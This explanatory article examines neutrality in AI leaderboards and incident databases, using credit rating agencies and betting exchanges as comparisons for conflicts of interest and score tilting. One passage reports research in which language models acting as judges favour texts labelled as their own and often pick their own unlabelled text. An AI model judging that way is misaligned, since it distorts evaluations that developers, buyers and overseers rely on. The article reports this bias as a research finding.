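# Platform neutrality in AI evaluation and incident databases

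## What AI leaderboards and incident databases do, and what neutrality requires

Leaderboards, evaluation hubs and incident databases collect evidence about many artificial intelligence (AI) systems and publish it so that the systems can be compared. An organisation that does this is an aggregator. The companies and developers whose systems it scores, ranks or records are its rated parties. Without aggregators, buyers and lawmakers would depend largely on what developers report about their own products. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". But an aggregator needs money, test material and access to the systems, and the rated parties are often the easiest source of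 all three. Platform neutrality concerns whether relying on them biases the published results in their favour.

### Three kinds of aggregator

A leaderboard ranks systems by a score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company, launched the fifth version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 58, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to VentureBeat, businesses use such scores to decide which AI system to deploy. Artificial Analysis also lists Bloomberg, J.P. Morgan and the US Federal Reserve among the institutions that have publicly referred to its work, though a reference is weaker evidence of reliance than a purchase or an investment.

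An evaluation hub gathers results from many tests and leaves more of the comparison to the reader. The non-profit research group Epoch AI runs one for researchers, practitioners and policymakers. It shows its own test results alongside those from official leaderboards and other primary sources, and readers can open a log of every exchange with the model for most of its own runs. Epoch AI says it does this work because a few people close to the technology hold most of the information about it, while investors, officials and journalists have to make decisions with limited, delayed information.

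AI incident databases record events, called incidents, in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The editors of the AI Incident Database give each incident a numbered record and attach news stories, court filings and official notices to it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, the database's founder, McGregor (2026), reports that The Guardian used the database's analysis in a story about deepfake fraud, and that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, based its common framework for incident reports partly on the database's earlier work.

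### From one test result to a published rank

Five steps separate the raw evidence from the published figure, and bias can enter at any of them. Artificial Analysis's index, for example, includes FrontierCode 2.0, a test by the coding company Cognition with 132 tasks from real open-source projects. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which makes 396 attempts, and the test counts for 15% of the index. Favouritism in a single attempt would hardly matter, because one attempt can move a model's index score by at most about 0.04 of a point. A rule that covers all 396 attempts can move the score by up to 15 points, so the rules deserve most of the scrutiny.

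**Admission.** The operator first decides which systems and tests to include. Artificial Analysis added FrontierCode 2.0 to its index on the day Cognition launched it, and removed three older tests. With the new tests and weights, the gap between the leader and the best model in the open-weights class (models whose developers release the parameters for anyone to download) grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure relies on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters had not yet been released; the best models that anyone could already download were 26 points behind the leader. A reasonable update to a test suite can evidently hurt a whole class of developers considerably, though nothing suggests that Artificial Analysis chose the tests to widen the gap. For incident reports, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) applies five admission criteria to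 every submission: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence.

**Measurement.** The model then attempts the task, with the operator setting the prompt, the tools, the amount of computation and other conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, for about ten times the cost per task. An operator who ran one company's model at maximum effort and a rival's at low effort could report every figure truthfully and still mislead. Settings can also differ without any intent to mislead. Epoch AI measured 55% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with a reported 65%. It attributed the difference to settings but could not trace the exact cause, because those who report scores often omit the prompt and other details. For an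 incident report, the equivalent step is for the editor to assess how close the source was to the event, how independent it is, and what date it supports.

**Scoring.** Software tests and a language model grade the code, and an attempt that fails any blocking check gets zero. Small rules can have large effects here too. In February 2025 Hugging Face, which hosts open models and ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, found that its software had rejected correct mathematical answers because of their formatting. It rescored 3,751 submissions. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average on that test rose by 4.66 percentage points and some models moved more than 200 places, although no model had changed. An incident editor similarly affects the count beside a company's name by deciding whether a report belongs to an existing record or a new one, and which company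 to tag as developer or deployer.

**Publication.** The operator next decides which results appear, when, and with what qualifications. Anyone who can see results before deciding whether to publish them can disclose selectively, publishing only the favourable ones. Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, sets out its rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Under these rules, nobody can halt the test of a released model once it starts, but the results of an unreleased model go privately to its developer. In an incident record, the comparable decision is how to word the entry, for instance whether its title states a harm as fact or as an allegation.

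Somebody always sees the questions or the results before the public does. Cognition, which builds coding agents, keeps the FrontierCode tasks private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but it has seen them all itself. Private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60% of the Artificial Analysis index. Keeping this material private protects the scores from one kind of gaming, but it also makes it more important to know who holds the material. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from Epoch AI. Epoch AI concedes in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its first announcement of the partnership did not explain who owned the data and who could see it. With incidents, the company whose system failed is often the first to know. McGregor argues that companies avoid writing such events down because plaintiffs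 could obtain the records in court. If so, the evidence never reaches a database editor.

### The name-swap test

An aggregator is neutral if its output would stay the same even if the rated parties swapped names, payments and relationships, as long as the evidence did not change. Tilt is a departure from neutrality, intended or not, that systematically favours some rated parties.

Researchers have run part of this test on language models that act as judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's texts with no author's name, with the true name, and with false names. In one comparison, the same text by Claude scored 60% under its own name and 18.48% under the name Gemini. A leaderboard that relied on such a judge and showed it the names would fail the test badly. Removing the names only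 partly helped. Each model still chose its own text between 45% and 50% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among three. A later experiment, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), found that labels could raise or lower scores depending on the judge, and that for research proposals they raised marks for novelty but lowered marks for feasibility. The later experiment leaves open whether hiding the author reliably removes the bias.

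Nobody can run the same experiment with payments and relationships. An outsider cannot make two companies swap their contracts with an operator and see how the ranking changes. Most of the argument about neutrality therefore rests on indirect evidence, and it is easy to mistake a related property for neutrality.

Accuracy is one such property. The faulty software at Hugging Face was inaccurate, but it rejected the same formats regardless of who had built the model, so swapping names would have changed nothing. Completeness is another. Atherton and McGregor warn that their database is "not a neutral mirror" of AI harms, since prominent companies and English-language reports are probably over-represented. That skew comes from the available evidence, which the name-swap test holds fixed. Editors could handle every report they receive neutrally and still produce counts that are little help in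 judging which company is safer.

A neutral platform still has to make judgements, such as whether coding should count for a quarter of an index or whether a chatbot's advice contributed to an injury. It can make them and stay neutral as long as it would decide the same way for any company. An editor who accepts a weak allegation because they already dislike the company has biased the record, even if nobody paid them to do it.

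Independence, finally, is the absence of ties of money, ownership, employment or access that would give an evaluator a reason to tilt. It describes the operator's situation, and neutrality describes the output. A small invented example separates the two. Companies A and B each submit a model to a test of 100 questions in English. A's model answers 80 correctly and B's answers 60. On a second test, in Hindi, B's model would have won by 75 to 50. As a measure of general ability the English test is biased towards A. The operator has nonetheless applied it neutrally, because whichever company owned the model that is better at English would have come first. (The Artificial Analysis index is itself mainly a test of English text, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* states.)

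Suppose A supplies 90% of the operator's income. The operator runs both models through the same program and publishes scores of 80 for A and 60 for B, and a university that repeats the test gets the same numbers. The operator has a serious conflict of interest, but its ranking is correct. If it had rerun questions after failed connections for A but not for B, A might have scored 82. The ranking would still be correct, but the operator would have biased the result in A's favor.

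A harder case is an operator that chose English because A funds it. The questions and scores are the same as before, but the operator would have chosen Hindi if the payments had been swapped. Test logs can show that an operator applied its rules evenly, but not why it chose them.

Independence matters in practice because outsiders can check ties far more easily than motives. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets a minimum standard for evaluators who work inside AI companies. They should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and any payment that depends on the outcome. An operator that meets this standard has fewer reasons to bias its results, though its tests may still be poor.

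### When an operator has a reason to tilt

Let R be the operator's income and sᵢ the score of party i. A direct incentive to tilt exists where R changes with sᵢ:

ΔR/Δsᵢ ≠ 0

The incentive favours party i over party j where an extra point for i is worth more to the operator than an extra point for j:

ΔR/Δsᵢ > ΔR/Δsⱼ

If every company pays a fixed $50,000 in advance, whatever its score, an extra point for any company earns the operator nothing, so there is no direct incentive to tilt the scores. If every company pays $1,000 for each point, the operator gains by inflating all the scores but has no reason to prefer one company to another. The published scores would be worthless as measurements, though the ranking might not change. If only A has such a contract, an extra point earns the operator $1,000 when it goes to A and nothing when it goes to B, so the condition for tilt holds. An aggregator's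 incentives are unequal in the same way when some developers buy its services and others, such as a university laboratory, cannot afford them.

Few operators would sign a contract that openly set a price for a score. Indirect incentives matter more, and the formula covers them once R includes expected future income. Suppose a client's $1 million contract is up for renewal, and a poor score would lower the chance of renewal from 90% to 70%. Giving the poor score would cost the operator $200,000 on average, even if scores appear nowhere in the contract. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls the risk from such revenue evaluator capture. The sums can be large. Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

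Access works in much the same way, without any payment. Developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe too hard risk losing that access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. An aggregator that cannot test the newest models soon has little to publish. Donors may withdraw their support after an unwelcome finding. The prospect of a job is harder to fit into the formula, because the benefit goes to a staff member who hopes to work for a rated party and would not appear in the operator's accounts.

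The operator also has a reputation to protect, which discourages tilting. If g is the gain from a tilt, p the chance that somebody discovers it and L the income the operator would then lose, the tilt pays only if g is greater than p × L. Published logs and repeat tests by outsiders raise p, and a loyal base of users who would leave after a scandal raises L. A conflict of interest therefore establishes a motive, but showing that the operator acted on it requires separate evidence.

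Each source of money brings its own version of the problem. The table gives the direction in which each could pull.

| Who pays | Why scores might affect the money | Possible direction of tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Rated party (the issuer-pays model) | A disappointed client may not renew | Up for clients, relative to developers who do not pay |
| User, such as a company choosing a system | Subscribers leave if scores mislead them | Mostly towards accuracy; also towards products that large subscribers already use or sell |
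| Investor | Backers profit from the operator's growth and from their other holdings | Up for companies in the backers' portfolios and for potential clients |
| Donor | Grants may follow the donor's view of AI | Up or down for all systems, or for developers the donor trusts or distrusts |
| State | Budgets depend on national policy | Up for domestic companies, down for foreign rivals |
| Whoever bears the losses, such as an insurer | A missed risk costs the payer money | Towards caution, and too low if alarming results justify higher premiums |

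The conflicts in the donor and state rows are the hardest to police. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. The arrangement in the last row looks the most promising in theory. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends particular attention to payment by insurers or regulators, because an insurer needs an accurate estimate of risk more than it needs a satisfied client. It concedes that there is little empirical evidence on how well such arrangements work.

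In practice, operators also mix funding sources. Epoch AI relies mainly on donations, but it has also done paid or collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the European Union's AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater, and it keeps part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. Readers can infer very little about such an operator from a label like "non-profit" or "commercial", so each tie needs its own check against the condition above.

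## Credit ratings: payment by the party being rated

A credit rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. Their grades run from AAA down to D, for default, in steps called notches. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are "investment grade", and many pension funds and insurers are allowed to buy only these. The borrower that sells the bond, called the issuer, usually pays the agency for the rating.

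Economists can use decades of data on ratings and defaults to test whether this issuer-pays model biases ratings. In 1974, S&P changed who paid it while Moody's continued to rate the same bonds. This was close to an experiment in switching who pays, which nobody can arrange for AI leaderboards.

### Why issuers began to pay

The agencies originally charged investors, but a rating is only a few letters long, and a subscriber could easily pass it on to people who had not paid. An issuer cannot free-ride in this way, because a rating of another issuer's bond does nothing for its own. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the economist Lawrence White, who noticed that this change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying.

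Regulation then made ratings hard to do without. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of recognised agencies, and regulators used those agencies' ratings to limit what banks, insurers and funds could hold. Both agencies had already switched to charging issuers, so the category cannot have caused that change, but it gave issuers a stronger reason to pay. It also kept competitors out. Mergers reduced the original seven recognised agencies to three, and the SEC admitted no new one until 2003. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) points out that under such rules ratings could affect demand for a bond even if they conveyed no information about its risk.

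The change let investors read the ratings for free, and the cost to issuers was modest. In 2008 S&P charged most corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500. A $500 million bond cost up to $212,500 to rate, and frequent issuers could negotiate a discount.

### How the average rises although no agency lies

Ratings shopping is a form of selective disclosure in which an issuer asks several agencies to rate a bond, then pays for and publishes only the best rating. Suppose a bond deserves BB+, one notch below investment grade, and each agency is honest but imprecise, independently arriving at BB, BB+ or BBB− with equal probability. An issuer that asks one agency gets the right rating on average. An issuer that asks three can publish BBB−, which is investment grade, if at least one of them arrives at it. The chance that none does is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about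 30%, so the issuer gets an investment-grade rating about 70% of the time.

| Agencies the issuer asks (it publishes the best rating) | Average error of the published rating | Chance of investment grade |
|---|---|---|
| One honest agency | None | 33% |
| Two honest agencies | 0.44 notches too high | 56% |
| Three honest agencies | 0.67 notches too high | 70% |
| Three agencies, one of which adds a notch | 1.19 notches too high | 85% |
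| Three agencies, all of which add a notch | 1.67 notches too high | 96% |

An auditor who checked any honest agency's files would find nothing wrong, because the bias arises only when the issuer chooses among the agencies.

The size of the bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. If they always agreed, issuers would gain nothing by shopping. If their errors were two notches instead of one, three honest agencies would produce an average error of 1.33 notches. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why ratings became inflated in the 2000s, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. They argue that the assets had become more complex, so honest agencies disagreed more about them and shopping became worthwhile.

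Now suppose one agency, C, adds a notch to every rating it gives. If the issuer buys only the highest rating and chooses at random when there is a tie, C's share of the business rises from 33% to 65%, and its two honest rivals fall to 17% each. This gives them a reason to copy C. Once they do, each agency again has a third of the business, but the average published rating is 1.67 notches too high.

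Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, work out when an agency would do what C does. In their model the agency privately learns whether a bond looks good or bad, and the issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating. Investors cannot tell at the time whether the agency was honest. If the bond defaults they can, and from then on they ignore the agency. (Real investors are seldom so well placed, as the authors acknowledge.) The condition for a profitable tilt is the one given earlier, with the fee f as the gain and the chance of discovery split in two: e, the chance that a bond that looks bad really is bad, and d, the chance that a bad bond defaults. With L again standing for what the agency would lose, giving a good rating to a bond that looks bad pays if

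f > e × d × L

With a fee of $200,000, e at 90% and d at 10%, investors catch the agency 9% of the time. It stays honest only if exposure would cost it more than about $2.2 million. In a boom, defaults are rarer and more investors take ratings at face value, and both changes strengthen the agency's incentive to inflate ratings. An important client also strengthens it, because an honest rating could lose the agency all of that client's future fees.

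Shopping and shading need different remedies. If the issuer had to pay before it saw the rating, C would have no reason to add its notch, at least in this model, but the issuer could still withhold ratings it disliked. If the issuer had to publish all three, the honest ratings would average out correctly, but C's extra notch would still raise the average by a third of a notch. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend both rules. They add that an agency that has already been paid has less reason to do careful work, so someone must also supervise its methods.

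### What happened when the payer changed

The cleanest evidence comes from S&P's switch to charging issuers in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the ratings that S&P and Moody's gave to the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

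A general loosening of standards would not explain this, because Moody's ratings of the same bonds provide the baseline. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. If S&P had changed its methods in 1974 for reasons unrelated to fees, the increase should not have been limited to those bonds.

A fifth of a category is a small difference, but the differences are much larger for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. A CDO pools many debts and sells claims on the pool in slices. The safest slice is paid first, so it can deserve AAA even if the debts in the pool do not. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses data from one of the three big agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. It compares the share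 of each pool that the agency's own model would have rated AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA.

Of the agency's adjustments, 84% were upwards, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. The agency added most to the CDOs with the lowest model results. In the bottom fifth, the AAA share was 42.6% under the model, and the agency granted 69.4%. In the top fifth, the share under the model was already about 85%, and the agency added almost nothing.

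Analysts are supposed to use judgement, but the CDOs with large upward adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, which suggests that the adjustments didn't correct for something the model had missed. Neither the manager's experience nor protections such as insurance explained the adjustments. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had kept to its model and its own default standards, the AAA slices would have been rated BBB on average and been worth about $86 billion less in total.

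This still does not prove that analysts adjusted the ratings to please clients. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts and that the SEC had found none. Griffin and Tang largely accept this. They note that the SEC examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, including one in which an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

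Politicians often proposed more competition as a remedy. Becker and Milbourn tested the idea on corporate bonds, using the growth of Fitch as a rival to the larger agencies. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share was one standard deviation (14 percentage points) higher, S&P's ratings were 0.19 notches higher, equivalent to upgrading about one firm in five by one notch.

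The ratings also became less informative. In industries where Fitch was weak, firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch was strong. Accounting figures did not become worse predictors of default where Fitch grew, which suggests that it had not just expanded in industries where defaults are hard to predict. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) later re-examined the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, and the American evidence remains ambiguous. Competition can also make ratings more informative, as happened with insurers' ratings when S&P arrived as a second agency, according to research that Becker and Milbourn cite.

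The effect of a new competitor seems to depend on who pays it. Xia (2014) studied how S&P's ratings changed after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to cover the same firms. The sample covered 588 firms between 1999 and 2011, according to the CFA Institute's (2014) summary. Once Egan-Jones covered a firm, S&P's rating of it became about three times as responsive to changes in its credit risk, which Xia measured with a standard model of default. S&P reacted only where Egan-Jones had given the lower rating. Xia attributes this to reputation, because S&P had more to fear from a published warning that it had missed.

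Later evidence gives less support for having investors pay for all ratings. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found S&P's ratings stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors bound by rating rules like such bonds because a good rating lets them earn the extra interest without setting aside extra capital. The improvement in Xia's study probably came from the presence of a second agency paid by a different party, rather than from investor payment itself.

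Ownership can also bias ratings. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied the two shareholders that together held about 23.5% of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favourable ratings to companies in which those shareholders had important stakes.

### When reputation restrains an agency

Rating agencies reply that nobody will pay for ratings investors no longer believe, so no single fee is worth damaging their reputation. In 2007 S&P told a stock analyst that reputation mattered more to it than revenue. The best support comes from Covitz and Harrison, who examined Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002 and concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. Becker and Milbourn themselves call that evidence strong.

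The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) adds a defence based on the crisis. Even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. This is evidence that the ratings put the securities in roughly the right order. But an agency that added three notches to every rating would preserve that order, and rules and contracts depend on the level of the rating. An insurer that may hold only investment-grade bonds can still lose money on bonds with inflated ratings, even if the bonds it was not allowed to buy were worse.

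Reputation should work best in the corporate bond market. An agency has many corporate clients, and if it had a thousand paying equal fees, losing one would cost it 0.1% of its income. Companies with public bonds also publish accounts, so outsiders can check ratings against the same figures. S&P and Moody's rate practically all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer has little chance to hide a bad rating. Several studies looked for ratings shopping in this market and found no support for it.

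Subprime mortgage securities had none of these protections. In an SEC sample, twelve banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the deals, or nearly 7% each on average, so an agency that offended one of them risked a noticeable loss of income. An arranger could also prevent an unwelcome rating by withholding the data. The products were new, and Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006 as the market grew. If an agency expects a boom like this to end, it has an extra reason to favor immediate income.

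Errors also take a long time to discover. Many corporate bonds receive their first rating ten or even twenty years before they mature, and the analyst responsible may well have left by then. This may be why Jiang and colleagues found a tilt even among corporate bonds, though reputation seems to have kept it small.

### What changed after 2008

In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached a three-year agreement with the three big rating agencies under which issuers of structured products would pay for the analysis in advance, whatever the result. The agreement addressed agencies shading their ratings to win business, but not issuers shopping for the best rating. The SEC barred agencies from advising on the products they rate and made them publish their track records. Congress told federal regulators to remove ratings from many of their rules. A proposal to have a board assign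 agencies to deals never took effect, and issuers still choose and pay their agencies.

Opinions differ on how much the reforms achieved. A practitioner's essay, stories.finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that the rules of 2006 to 2010 failed to improve ratings and that one of them made ratings shopping worse. It approves of reducing the use of ratings in capital rules, which removed one reason to inflate them. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* also blames regulators' reliance on ratings more than who pays for them.

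The SEC still supervises the rating agencies and published its latest annual staff report on them in April 2026, but part of the problem seems to have moved to private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies. *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (Royal Gazette, 2026) reports new research that found ratings in this $1.8 trillion market systematically understate risk. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the association of US state insurance regulators was adding checks on the ratings and valuations behind insurers' holdings. An insurer needs less capital if its loans have good ratings, so the borrower and the investor may both want a high grade, and making the investor pay for the rating would not help much.

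### How far the comparison with AI evaluation goes

AI leaderboards have an extreme form of the photocopier problem because anyone can repeat a score for free. An operator that hopes to fund itself through readers' subscriptions will therefore be tempted to seek money from developers instead. Developers can also shop for scores. One that privately tests three equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score gets the same kind of upward bias as an issuer that picks the highest rating from three honest agencies, which is why selective disclosure on Arena deserves attention. When test questions are public, developers can estimate their scores in advance, much as the bankers who built CDOs could use the agencies' software for free and usually tell what rating a deal would get before asking for one.

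This conflict of interest is worse in AI because only a handful of developers build the leading models. An evaluator that depends on their fees is closer to an agency rating subprime mortgages for twelve arrangers than to one with thousands of corporate clients.

A bond may keep its rating for years, while a leading AI model can have a successor within months, so buyers may have moved on to the next model by the time somebody exposes an inflated score. However, an outsider can rerun a public test on a released model within days, without the developer's permission. These reruns are the equivalent of the unpaid ratings that limit ratings shopping for corporate bonds, and bond investors have no comparably quick way to check a default forecast. Outsiders cannot run this check on unreleased models, because the developer controls access as completely as a CDO's arranger controlled the data. Keeping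 test questions private also hinders the check, though there is a good reason for doing so.

AI has no equivalent of default, and this is the hardest difference to overcome. A default is a public, dated event that does not depend on the agency's opinion. Becker and Milbourn needed a record of which firms defaulted to show that ratings had become worse at predicting default. A model that scored 58 when it deserved 55 will never fail in a way that proves the score wrong, and a disappointed buyer cannot easily tell whether the score was inflated, the prompt was badly written, or the task was unsuitable. Harmful incidents provide some evidence about safety ratings, but incident counts depend heavily on how many people use a system and who reports the harm. These problems make d very low in the formula above. If d were 1% instead of 10%, the agency would stay honest over a $200,000 fee only if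 exposure would cost it more than $22 million.

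## Exchanges and bookmakers: fees on volume or a stake in the outcome

A rating agency can lose a client by giving an honest rating. Betting exchanges avoid that conflict, at least in theory, because they earn the same fee whoever wins. Bookmakers take bets on the same events but gain or lose money depending on the result, so comparing the two shows how a stake in the outcome affects an operator. Betting also affects AI leaderboards directly, since traders now wager millions of dollars on which company will rank first.

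### One bet under two business models

A bookmaker sets the odds and takes the other side of every bet. Odds of 1.90 mean that a winning stake of 100 returns 190. Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.90 on each of two teams, and customers stake 700 on A and 300 on B. If A wins, the bookmaker pays out 1,330 and loses 330. If B wins, it pays out 570 and gains 430, so it is 760 better off if B wins. If customers had staked 500 on each team, it would have gained 50 either way.

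An exchange lets customers bet against each other. If it matches a 500 bet on team A with a 500 bet on team B at even odds and charges 2% of the winner's profit, it earns 10 whichever team wins.

The bookmaker can reduce its risk by shading the odds, which means moving them away from its own estimate of the chances. If it cuts A to 1.80 and raises B to 2.00, and bettors stake another 150 on B as a result, it loses only 110 if A wins and gains 250 if B wins. It would do the same if the teams were equally good and A had more loyal fans, so its odds partly reflect who its customers are. An exchange has no such reason to change the price.

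Exchanges and bookmakers also treat skilled customers differently. A customer who makes 1,000 bets of 100 on evenly priced matches and picks the winner 55% of the time can expect to win 4,500 from a bookmaker offering odds of 1.90. The bookmaker therefore has a good reason to limit the customer's bets or close the account. On an exchange, other customers bear the losses, and the exchange collects about 2,000 in fees.

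A fee on profits leaves the exchange with a small stake in the outcome when the odds are uneven. If bettors put 700 on A and 300 on B, a 2% fee on profits yields 6 if A wins and 14 if B wins. A fixed charge per contract would remove that stake.

The bookmaker's income R depends on the result, while the exchange's hardly does. Like the bookmaker, an AI aggregator that owns shares in one developer has a stake in the result, with the added problem that it also decides who wins.

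### Where exchanges fall short of neutrality

Prediction markets are exchanges for contracts on future events. A contract usually pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. The two largest are Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that their combined monthly volume rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026.

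An exchange that charges fees on volume gains by listing whatever people will trade most often, whether or not the trades make prices more accurate. Polymarket roughly tripled its daily volume within months with cryptocurrency contracts that last five or fifteen minutes. A leaderboard that charged for each test would have a similar reason to encourage frequent retesting, even if readers learned little from the extra results.

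Large traders bring in the most fees, so an exchange may want to give them better terms. US rules already require impartial access and comparable fees for customers who receive the same service, as the CFTC's *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026) explains. In August 2026 the agency's staff warned exchanges against secret discount codes, informal VIP access and faster data for selected customers. According to *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope* (Chmiel, 2026), the staff also worried about steep volume bonuses, because traders can reach a target through wash trades, in effect trading with themselves. The staff wanted uniform terms within each category of customer, but an exchange could still favour one firm by defining a category so narrowly that no other firm fits it.

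Ownership creates a more serious conflict. A market maker offers to buy and to sell at all times and hopes to earn the difference between the two prices. New exchanges need one because few people will trade where nobody is quoting a price. Some exchanges use a firm from their own corporate group. Suppose customers again want to stake 700 on A and 300 on B, at even odds, and the exchange's affiliate supplies the missing 400 on B. The group then has almost the same stake in the result as the bookmaker.

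| Operator | Result if A wins | Result if B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker with 700 on A and 300 on B | −330 | +430 |
| Bookmaker with 500 on each | +50 | +50 |
| Exchange matching 500 with 500 | +10 | +10 |
| Exchange whose affiliate adds 400 on B | −386 | +406 |

Kalshi has such an affiliate, Kalshi Trading. In the *Hallman v Kalshi complaint* (2025), customers allege that the company presents itself as a neutral exchange between independent participants while its affiliate acts as "the house". In November 2025, Kalshi co-founder Luana Lopes Lara called a class action over the same practice baseless. She said that Kalshi Trading is a separate team, gets no preferential access and is "not profitable". The affiliate accounted for less than 6% of the market-making volume in sports that month. In *Kalshi Co-Founder Says In-House Trading Arm 'Not Profitable'*, O'Boyle (2025) puts that at up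 to about $310 million and notes that the share may be higher in less popular markets, where outside market makers are scarcer.

The small share limits the possible harm. The lack of profit is a weaker defence, because a firm that loses money on average can still gain a great deal from one result. Neither figure measures how large a position Kalshi Trading held on any single event.

Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Builds In-House Trading Team as It Re-Enters the US* (2025) reports that Polymarket was also recruiting traders for a unit that could bet against its customers. Polymarket declined to comment. Chepkova (2025) reports in *Crypto.com's Plan to Trade Against Users Puts "No House" Model Under Scrutiny* that Crypto.com was hiring for a similar desk.

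By July 2026 the CFTC knew of about eight exchanges whose affiliates made markets in this way. It pointed out that exchanges must police trading on their platforms, so an exchange with such an affiliate may have to "investigate and, if warranted, discipline the source of its own revenue". It proposed to bar affiliates from trading on their own exchanges except as genuine market makers. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, lists the conditions. The affiliate would have to continuously quote prices for both buying and selling, and let everyone else's orders at the same price be filled first. The exchange would need separate staff, systems and offices, and an outside firm would have to monitor the affiliate.

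The proposal also forbids directional bets, but *CFTC Rule Proposal* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports that the agency decided against a fixed limit on positions, since even a genuine market maker can end up with far more on one side. The 400 in the example could therefore still arise. PTG (2026), a trade group whose member firms compete with these affiliates, wants strict limits. Comments closed on 5 October 2026. The CFTC has since completed two rules on other matters. One makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*), and the other covers which kinds of event contract are in the public interest.

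In a separate dispute, Polymarket has faced a backlash from users because anonymous cryptocurrency traders settle some contested outcomes in an online chatroom (Bloomberg Law, *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders*, 2025). If nobody knows who these traders are, there is no way to check whether they have bet on the outcome themselves.

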